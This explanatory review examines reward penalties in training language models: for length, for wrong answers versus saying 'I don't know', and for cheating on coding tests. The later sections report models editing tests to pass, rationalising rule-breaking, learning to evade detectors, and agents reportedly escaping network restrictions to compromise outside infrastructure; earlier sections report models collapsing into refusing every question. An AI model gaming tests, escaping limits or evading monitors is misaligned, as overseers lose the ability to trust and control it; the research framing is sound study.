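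The other methods in the comparison don't support the argument either. Of the nine formulas in the appendix, only one gives a long wrong answer a lower reward than a short one. It subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every answer, and the model trained on it ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens. Another, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 and still ended at 55.8%. Lee and colleagues count collapses in eight out of eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers, and in one out of six without. Those counts add up to 14 methods, although they describe 11. The printed formulas for all the methods that collapsed give short correct answers a higher reward than long ones. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only correctness, kept its accuracy at 88.8% and still shortened its answers by 26%.

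### Collapse in the other direction

Some models trained to be brief end up writing far too much. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewarded short correct answers and ignored the length of wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues recommend. Training was stable until the model had shortened its answers by a factor of about 1.6. Then length jumped to the maximum, accuracy fell to zero and the output became pure repetition. The paper attributes this to a minimum number of tokens needed to solve a problem of a given difficulty. Below that minimum the model fails, and the reward does not penalise long wrong answers.

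He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, saw a milder version with a length penalty on all answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on y − ℓ/L, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers at first became shorter and stayed correct, but the average length later rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. This happened even though the reward has the same sign as the one Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis, and a much larger weight. He and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, so more of its answers became incoherent. When they rewarded length instead, answers grew, but later in training the extra tokens were increasingly spent on circular reasoning.

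### Other diagnoses

Peng and colleagues blame the group mean. In their example of a standard reward, a correct answer earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0. Let n of the G answers be correct, with average length L̄. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

(1 − n/G) − γ(ℓ − (n/G) × L̄)

The formula compares an answer's length ℓ with only a fraction of the average correct length. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,000. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is shorter than the average correct answer, but it loses points for exceeding the baseline by 2,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline.

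The effect does occur in that formula, but it lowers every correct answer's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which correct answers training favours. It only narrows the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation can restore that gap, and restores it fully when all the correct answers are the same length.

Their own method compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the penalty by the share of correct answers in the group. When they removed the first part, accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 and fell from 26.5% to 25.4% on AIME 2025. Answers to the AIME problems grew from 9,616 tokens to 11,111, although dilution should have made them shorter. Removing the second part lowered AIME accuracy further, to 21.9%, its level before training. When Feng and colleagues stopped adjusting for difficulty, accuracy also fell, from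 93.1% to 80.2% on MATH-500.

These methods are based on the idea that a fixed penalty weight is too strong for hard problems and too weak for easy ones. He et al. question the underlying assumption that harder problems benefit from longer reasoning. They sorted problems by how often a model solved them and compared its shorter and longer answers. Length made little difference to accuracy on problems the model solved less than a quarter or more than three-quarters of the time. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and lower for shorter or longer answers. This doesn't contradict the gains from adjusting for difficulty, since the model had not yet been trained to be brief.

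*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests shopping searches, gives a simpler reason to distrust token counts. Short reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular search without reading the input. A length penalty treats both cases the same. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model stopped reasoning and its suggestions no longer reflected the request. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also criticises length as a measure of overthinking, and instead looks for the point at which the model drifts away from its answer.

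### Remedies

Several groups now apply length terms only to correct answers. For each problem, Han and colleagues give the largest bonus to the shortest correct answer and the smallest to the longest correct answer. They also train on reasoning they have shortened themselves, because the model rarely produces short reasoning on its own. Trained this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 4.6% more accurate on Olympiad problems while writing 46.3% less.

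*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) adds a bonus for short, reliably correct answers and never subtracts anything, so that training doesn't penalise a long correct answer as if it were wrong. Ordinary GRPO can still penalise it, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If two short correct answers earn 4 points each, a long correct one 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 2.25, so training makes the long correct answer less likely.

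He et al. let the sign of the length term vary. They split each group of answers into a shorter and a longer half, then penalise length if the shorter half is more accurate, reward it if the longer half is, and ignore it if the two are equal. Accuracy on one contest was up to 4 points higher than with plain GRPO, and Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training. But when the method rewards length, a wrong answer of the maximum length scores 1, about as much as a very short correct one.

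Lee and colleagues combine three measures in a reward called ACOER:

- Only correct answers get a length term.
- The program judges length against a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers but never below 512 tokens.
- The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by more than 2 points over 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% at a time.

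After 1,200 steps the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start. Its accuracy fell only on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

This is the best balance of length and accuracy in the study, but it comes from a single run, and the simple correct-only reward also survived one run before failing in another. The average of 2,134 tokens is also close to the length at which the other runs began to fail. The third measure is weak in all-correct groups, where the weight cancels out, so lowering it doesn't weaken the length penalty there. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would fix that but make training noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The printed formula is also not enough to reproduce ACOER, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number for any answer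 more than about 2% longer than the recent average.

### Length penalties that helped

In some training runs, a length penalty prevents collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) scored a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers to questions about sound. Without the length penalty, answers grew until training became unstable, but with it their length levelled off. Under plain GRPO, which had neither the step scores nor the penalty, answers shrank almost to nothing. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a length penalty to counter padding that a learned reward model had encouraged.

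*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious penalty on a model with 15 billion parameters. The penalty is zero until an answer nears the limit of 16,000 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 point at the limit. One version applies the same penalty to every problem. The other multiplies the penalty for correct answers by the share of the group that is correct, so a correct answer at the limit loses only 0.25 points if a quarter of the group is correct. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

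| Test | Before training | Fixed penalty | Penalty scaled by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

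Scaling by difficulty gave better accuracy on all four tests, with a modest increase in length. The gain over the original model is harder to attribute, because the training itself teaches the model to solve problems and there was no run without a length penalty for comparison. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point difference there is two problems.

Pardinas and colleagues always applied the full penalty, which rises continuously with length, to wrong answers close to the limit, and they report no collapse. They chose the model from step 250, too early for a failure like those at steps 600 to 1,000 in Lee and colleagues' runs to appear. But the shape of the penalty also matters, because shortening an answer that is already clear of the limit doesn't increase the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for cutting its reasoning down to a guess. On AIME problems, the trained model took about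 as many reasoning steps as the original and used about 35% fewer tokens per step in its correct answers.

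## Points off for wrong answers: when a language model says it does not know

A penalty for wrong answers is one of the few whose size a designer can calculate. Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, when they could say "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

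p − (1 − p)λ

which is above 0 when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A designer who wants an answer only when p exceeds some threshold t sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. At the threshold, answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected score, just as driving and staying parked do at the indifference point for crashes in driving research. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

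The designer can get the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scale with the penalty. The subtraction doesn't change which response is best because every question ends after one answer, whereas a walking robot's alive bonus can affect the best behaviour because it adds up over episodes of different lengths.

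### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is at least as good as admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" always earns zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper argues that guessing persists, despite methods for reducing it, because developers tune and select models using these scores. A few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

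They propose writing the threshold and the penalty into each question, as some human exams do. The right penalty depends on the use, and developers are unlikely to agree on one. If the question doesn't state it, a bold model wins under small penalties and a cautious one under large penalties. If it does, a single model can adapt and do best at every threshold. (Their paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip for 3.)

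In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models said "I don't know" more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have beaten them. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The formula relies on a model being able to estimate its own accuracy, and these models overestimated theirs.

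The researchers also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

### Training with three rewards

A developer can also use the penalty in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. They trained with GRPO, the method from the previous section that compares each answer with others to the same question. A second language model graded the answers.

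They also varied the reward for "I don't know". If it earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the probability of being right, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on factual questions with web pages supplied. The last two columns show the percentage of right answers minus the penalty times the percentage of wrong ones.

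| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

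The model's behaviour changed in the direction the formula predicts. With 0 points for "I don't know", errors fell by more than half and the share of right answers still rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their main score deducts 1 point per error, the same penalty used to train that version. If an error loses 3 points instead, the version trained with 0.5 points for "I don't know" does best.

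The result also depended on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule-based program, the trained model said "I don't know" to 96.4% of the questions and got none right. A strict program can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If it rejects half of the correct answers, a model that is right 80% of the time gets credit only 40% of the time. If answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of credit is above 50%, that model does best by not answering.

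### Models that stop answering

Other groups have found that small changes in these rewards can make a model stop answering. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested each model on about 100 questions. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

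| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

In the first row, neither model had any reason to abstain, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 68%. Granite mostly stopped answering once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen3, whose average was above all four thresholds, kept answering most questions.

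The Granite model in the last row never answered and received 0.30 points per question. The version in the row above, which still gave some right answers, would have received about 0.32 on the same scale, so never answering lowered the reward by only about 0.02.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested the role of average accuracy more directly. The model got 70.1% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, answering everything breaks even with refusing everything at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 points per wrong answer. The researchers trained the model with penalties above and below that value. At four times the break-even penalty, about 9.4, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems in both runs, and refused even those it had always solved before. At 1.25 times the break-even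 penalty, it improved fast enough to keep answering.

A penalty of 9.4 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 90%. Under the best policy, which the formula describes, the model would have kept answering the problems it was sure of, but training found a different policy.

Che and colleagues explain the difference. A language model doesn't learn separately for each question whether to answer. If it loses points on the hard questions, training makes "I don't know" more likely on all questions, including the easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering every question lost points on average. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering on a set of 500 easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right about 95% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward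 signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

The model then has difficulty recovering. If it answers with probability a, the reward's effect on training is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Developers often add a second penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so it does not reveal the problem.

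*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with TruthRL's rewards. Early in training, many groups of answers included wrong answers and "I don't know" but no correct answers, so GRPO pushed the model towards "I don't know". In runs with small batches, the model soon refused every question, and learning stopped because all its answers earned the same reward.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided this collapse because its models could consult documents and so didn't lose points on average by answering. The table above supports that for Llama, which scored 5.3 before training. But Wei and colleagues also trained a Qwen model without documents. It started with a negative score, with 31% right and 48% wrong, and still answered a third of the questions after training. A negative starting score can therefore lead to collapse, but doesn't always.

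The opposite failure also occurs. Jha and colleagues' Granite model almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended maths problems before training, so it had almost no chance to learn that saying so would earn a higher reward than a wrong answer.

### When normalisation erases the penalty

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the designer's choice of λ, just as it can cancel the weight of a length penalty. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, seven of them "I don't know", which scores 0, and one a wrong answer that loses 9 points. The mean is −1.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.98, so the wrong answer has an advantage of about −2.65. Its advantage would be the same with a penalty of 1 point, and a correct answer worth 1 point in its place would have an advantage of about +2.65.

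Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the threshold moves to 50%. In that case, a developer who sets a penalty of 9 trains the model to answer questions it gets right only 60% of the time. This effect made no difference in TruthRL, where the penalty was already 1. It also doesn't explain the silence in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, because they left out the division.

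### Whether caution carries over to new subjects

Wei and colleagues trained their Llama model only on factual questions, but it also made fewer errors in grade-school maths (12.7% instead of 16.3%) and got slightly more problems right. Gao and colleagues used the same rewards with a different set of factual questions and got mixed results. The last column gives the penalty per error above which the trained model outscores the original.

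| Model and test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Training pays if the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biomedical questions | 55.8% → 39.0% | 43.9% → 4.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen, biomedical questions | 43.2% → 25.2% | 35.0% → 7.0% | 0.6 |
| Llama, mixed reasoning | 64.3% → 53.4% | 33.6% → 18.5% | 0.7 |
| Qwen, mixed reasoning | 67.5% → 61.5% | 26.7% → 22.9% | 1.6 |
| Llama, grade-school maths | 83.7% → 85.5% | 15.8% → 11.5% | 0 |
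| Qwen, grade-school maths | 89.1% → 88.5% | 10.4% → 8.5% | 0.3 |

Gao and colleagues regard the lost right answers as a sign of excessive caution. But when answers are scored with the penalty of 1 used in training, only Qwen on mixed reasoning did worse than before. On the biomedical questions, Llama's accuracy fell by 17 points, while its error rate fell by 40. That tradeoff is good for many medical uses but not for a quiz.

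### Proposed repairs

Gao and colleagues make the reward for "I don't know" depend on the other answers in the group. It loses 1 point, the same as an error, if any answer in the group is correct, and earns 1 point if none is. In the first stage, only correct answers are rewarded on half the training questions, so that the model doesn't stop trying to answer early in training. Trained this way, Llama got 57.7% of the biomedical questions right and 9.5% wrong, clearly better than with fixed rewards.

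However, the method drops the 50% threshold. A question counts as known if the model gets it right even once in a group of attempts, so the model should guess. On the kind of questions it trained on, Qwen answered 26.3% correctly and 24.2% incorrectly with this method, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% under the fixed rewards. If each wrong answer loses one point, the fixed rewards score higher.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for applying a 50% threshold to every question, regardless of difficulty. It instead proposes a reward of 1 − 2p for "I don't know", where p is the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct. An attempt receives 2p − 1 on average, which is greater than 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 50%. The threshold therefore stays at 50%, and the new reward only doubles the difference between the average reward for attempting an answer and the reward for saying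 "I don't know".

Che and colleagues remove "I don't know" from training. The model always answers and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developer applies the threshold afterwards. The reward for confidence is 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance that the answer is correct.

On its own, this reward can favour deliberate wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0 earns 1. The researchers prevent this by adding a bonus of more than 1 point for a correct answer. With a bonus of 2, the share of questions that the small model would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's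 internal activity and did not test whether a model could learn to state it in words. This design lets a developer change the threshold without retraining the model.

### What three outcomes leave out

The formula gives the penalty a clear meaning because there are only three outcomes and the designer can say how they compare. A penalty of 9 means that one error cancels nine correct answers. The 0.25-point penalty for a lane change in the driving reward and the weight on a robot's torque have no such clear meaning, because their effects depend on how often they apply and on the other rewards available to the agent.

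Even for questions and answers, it is a simplification to count only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"). Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that overstating a lift's capacity limit does more harm than making up an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. A biography may contain one false date or ten. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. To score all of these, a designer has to give each its own value, and a single threshold no longer determines the penalties.

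## Penalties for cheating: faults that a detector must catch

A language model that writes code can pass its tests without solving the problem. For example, it can edit the tests, or write a program that returns the right outputs for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others. Training usually rewards passing the tests, so it reinforces these tricks along with honest solutions. Developers can run a detector, such as a program that compares files or a second language model, over the model's work and subtract points whenever it flags cheating. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so some cheating goes unpenalised and some honest work loses points.

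### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point. Honest work passes with probability h and cheating with probability v. The detector flags a share q of cheating attempts and a share f of honest ones, and each flag subtracts p points. On average, honest work earns h − fp and cheating earns v − qp. If q is greater than f, honest work earns more when

p > (v − h)/(q − f)

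The model can also submit nothing and earn 0. Honest work beats that only when

p < h/f

The penalty has to lie between these two values. Suppose h is 0.3, v is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If the detector catches half of all cheats, any penalty between 1.33 and 6 works. If it catches only a tenth of them, no penalty works, because it would have to be both above 12 and below 6.

| Penalty | Honest work earns | Cheating earns, q = 0.5 | Cheating earns, q = 0.1 | Best choice, q = 0.5 | Best choice, q = 0.1 |
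|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | cheat | cheat |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.60 | work honestly | cheat |
| 7 | −0.05 | −2.60 | 0.20 | submit nothing | cheat |
| 10 | −0.20 | −4.10 | −0.10 | submit nothing | submit nothing |

With the weaker detector, the model switches directly from cheating to doing nothing as the penalty rises. Similarly, the delivery robot on the 26-step map either crossed the flower bed or stayed at home.

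A penalty can satisfy both limits only if q/f is greater than v/h. In this example v/h is 3, so the detector has to flag cheats more than three times as often as honest work. Reducing false alarms therefore helps as much as catching more cheats. If the weaker detector flagged only 1% of honest work, any penalty between about 6.7 and 30 would work.

The window stays open when the developer checks only a sample of the work. If the developer runs the better detector on a random tenth of attempts, q and f both fall to a tenth of their values and the window moves to between 13.3 and 60. So, on average at least, a larger penalty can make up for rare checks but not for a detector that distinguishes poorly between honest work and cheating.

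The condition is hardest to meet on hard problems. If honest work succeeds only 2% of the time, v/h is 45, and no detector with f at 0.05 can meet the condition. The developer can still stop the cheating with a penalty above v/q, which is 1.8 for the better detector, but the model then does best by submitting nothing.

### When the developer knows who cheated

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding task in which a program can identify every cheat. The model gets a few numbers and must combine all of them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it returns both. It can cheat by changing the test so that any answer passes, or by replacing the target with a number it can reach. The training reward depends on the returned test. The researchers also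 check the answer against the original problem, which gives the true reward.

They first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was open throughout.

The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, in which a model imitates solutions from a stronger one. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B had not cheated before, but after imitating these solutions it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and eventually cheated on 96% of problems.

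To discourage this, Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 1 − p for a pass obtained by cheating and 0 for a failure. All three values of p they tried (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of correct answers recovered and kept rising. Adding instructions not to cheat to the prompt during training reduced cheating faster, but the stricter wording brought the share of correct answers down to zero and the milder one left it at only about 40%.

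A caught cheat still earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points in this scheme. If cheating always passes, honest work earns more only when the model solves more than a fraction 1 − p of the problems, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. On a problem the model cannot solve, cheating earns more than an honest failure under all three penalties, which may explain some of the cheating that remained.

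The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training set. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it cut the proportion of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests from 0.38 to 0.15. On LeetCode problems, which are harder, it cut the proportion from 0.14 to 0.03. But the HumanEval proportion was 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalty removed only about two-thirds of the increase. A second language model labelled the cheats, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

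These results depend on knowing reliably when the model cheated. A wrong answer can pass the test only if the model has tampered with a file, and a program can detect that exactly by comparing the returned files with the originals. In the terms used above, q is 1 and f is 0, so the penalty has no upper limit. Khalifa and colleagues present the penalty as less demanding than training on the true reward, which needs an exact check of every answer. But in this environment the file comparison supplies the same information, so they could have set p to 1 or more with no extra work. Many coding tasks have no exact check, and cheating on them does not always change a file.

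Removing the cheats from the o4-mini solutions before the models imitated them gave the best result. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the share of correct answers reached about 78%. This filtering also needs an exact check, but only once, on a fixed set of examples. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where possible and the penalty otherwise.

### Penalties from 0.5 to 10

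Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of penalties in *HACKTRACE*. Their detector gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times that score. Their prompt presented matching the example outputs as success, so the model readily learned to cheat. The table gives averages over the first 120 training steps, measured on problems outside the training set. The last column counts only honest solutions that also passed hidden tests.

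| λ | Reward for a cheat that passes and scores 1 | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest and correct, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 15.6% |

A penalty of 0.5 worked in Countdown-Code but made almost no difference in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. This may be because their model had more to gain from cheating. With a near-perfect detector, the penalty has to exceed that gain, v − h. In Countdown-Code, the model could learn to solve nearly 80% of the problems honestly, so cheating gained it only about 0.2 points. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, honest solutions passed the visible tests in no more than about 30% of attempts, even with large penalties, so cheating could gain up to 0.7.

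A penalty of 1 is only slightly above that limit. A cheat that passes with a detector score of 0.9 still earns 0.1 points, which is more than an honest failure earns. Training at this weight worked slowly, and cheating had disappeared when the researchers next measured it, between steps 260 and 360.

A penalty of 10 reduced cheating much more than a penalty of 2 over the first 120 steps, but 2 may be enough. On a slightly different set of training problems, 2.4% of passing solutions were cheats with a penalty of 2, and 4.7% with a penalty of 10. The model kept working even at a penalty of 10, so the detector must have given honest solutions very low scores. With h at 0.3, honest work earns a positive reward at that penalty only if its average score is below 0.03.

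Jiang and colleagues also warn that penalising what a detector catches can teach a model to avoid detection.

### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

In theory, a developer can deter a fault that happens rarely, or that the detector rarely catches, by making the penalty very large. *TAP* (2026) tested this on agents that should check for danger before they act, multiplying the penalties by 4 and by 8. Most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first.

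As with penalties for length and for wrong answers, the cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts, one might check first and score slightly lower because of the extra effort. If no attempt causes an accident, the careful one gets the lowest score and an advantage of about −2.6, however small the difference. If one of the other seven causes an accident, the careful attempt's advantage becomes positive, but it can't exceed about 0.38, however large the penalty. If every group were like this, training would favour checking only if accidents occurred in at least seven groups for every group without one.

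The same division may explain why a λ of 10 did no better than a λ of 2 against cheating. Once a detected cheat ranks below an honest failure, a larger penalty mostly increases the standard deviation. The division also weakens the case for rare checks with severe penalties. If the developer inspects one attempt in ten, most small groups contain few flags or none, and in a group without flags a successful cheat scores as well as honest work.

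### An argument against relying on detectors

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives of agents that work on their own for long periods. The agent earns points for accomplishing a mission and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average after penalties, training favours breaking it.

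Baum is mainly concerned with how such an agent comes to interpret safety rules. A person who reads "do not connect to outside systems" can take the rule as evidence of what its author wants and avoid similar actions that the rule does not mention. An agent trained on detected violations has a reason to treat the rule as an obstacle. Its reward depends on whether the monitor flags its actions, so the rule's purpose matters only if it helps the agent predict what will be flagged.

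The analysis also covers motivated reasoning, in which an agent reinterprets evidence to fit the outcome it wants. *Trilemma* (2026) documents an agent that recognises a claim is false and then concludes that making it is "not a lie". Baum argues that training can favour such reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. Methods like GRPO could have this effect because they reinforce every token of a high-scoring response, including the argument that led the agent to break the rule. Reasoning that leads the agent to stop instead earns less reward, so it becomes rarer.

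According to Baum, extra training in good behaviour may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell this training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during the training. More training can then make the agent less safe. Better monitors lead to a contest in which even one loss might be unacceptable for developers. Baum wants methods under which more training makes agents safer.

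Baum's example is a July 2026 incident that *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) also analyses. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which meant they would lose at most the credit for the task.

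In the notation above, h was close to zero, and a detected violation earned 0, the same as stopping. An unauthorised attempt could therefore never do worse than stopping, and did better if it had any chance of succeeding undetected. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had no reward left to lose by making such an attempt.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to change the agent's incentives. Gans and Holden start from the economics of law enforcement, in which a person avoids committing an offence when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Fines on people are limited by what they can pay, but the developer of an AI agent writes its training objective and can subtract more reward than the task earns. They show that rare random checks can then deter every type of agent in their model, provided that evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot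 learn in advance whether a check is coming.

If an agent can easily destroy the evidence, no penalty or frequency of checks will deter every type of agent. The developer then has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from breaking the rule. One suggestion is to give credit for stopping.

The credit needed for stopping depends on the penalty. For example, a model might face a problem with no honest solution, where cheating passes 90% of the time and a detector catches half of all cheats. If detection only cancels the reward, cheating earns 0.45 on average, so the credit must exceed 0.45. A credit that large would also make the model stop on ordinary problems that it can solve 30% of the time. If each flag instead subtracts 2 points, cheating earns −0.1 on average and honest work on an ordinary problem earns 0.2, assuming 5% false alarms. A credit of 0.1 then makes stopping the best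 choice on the impossible problem without discouraging honest work on the ordinary one.

These calculations assume that training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward. The results with GRPO suggest that it often doesn't, so a penalty that should, by these calculations, deter cheating may fail in training.

That gap between incentives and outcomes also counts against Baum's argument. In Countdown-Code, cheating always increased the reward, yet six of the eight models did not learn it from reinforcement learning alone. The self-driving system Gigaflow drove very safely even though its reward would have made far more dangerous driving worthwhile. These results are only somewhat reassuring, because fewer than 200 bad examples among 15,599 were enough to make one of those six models cheat almost all the time.

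Tests of more advanced coding agents give mixed evidence about how agents treat rules. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on seven models given tasks in which a test contradicted the written instructions. Five of the models cheated, and in the conditions chosen for comparison they did so in 88% of their episodes. Their justifications resemble the motivated reasoning that Baum describes. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and others treated the ban on cheating as applying only in normal cases.

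When the experimenters added one sentence stating which requirement took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. In 279 of these, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. An agent that regarded rules purely as obstacles would have had little reason to change its behaviour so completely. The agents seem more likely to have learned to resolve unclear instructions in favour of the measured goal. Training that rewards passing tests could readily produce that habit, which developers can correct more easily than a general disregard for rules.

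Many agents are also open about what they have done. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned the faulty test in about 51% of final reports after cheating and about 83% after honest work. Versions that cheated less also mentioned it more often. An automatic count found that versions released before July 2026 mentioned it in 55% of honest episodes, and later versions in 87%.

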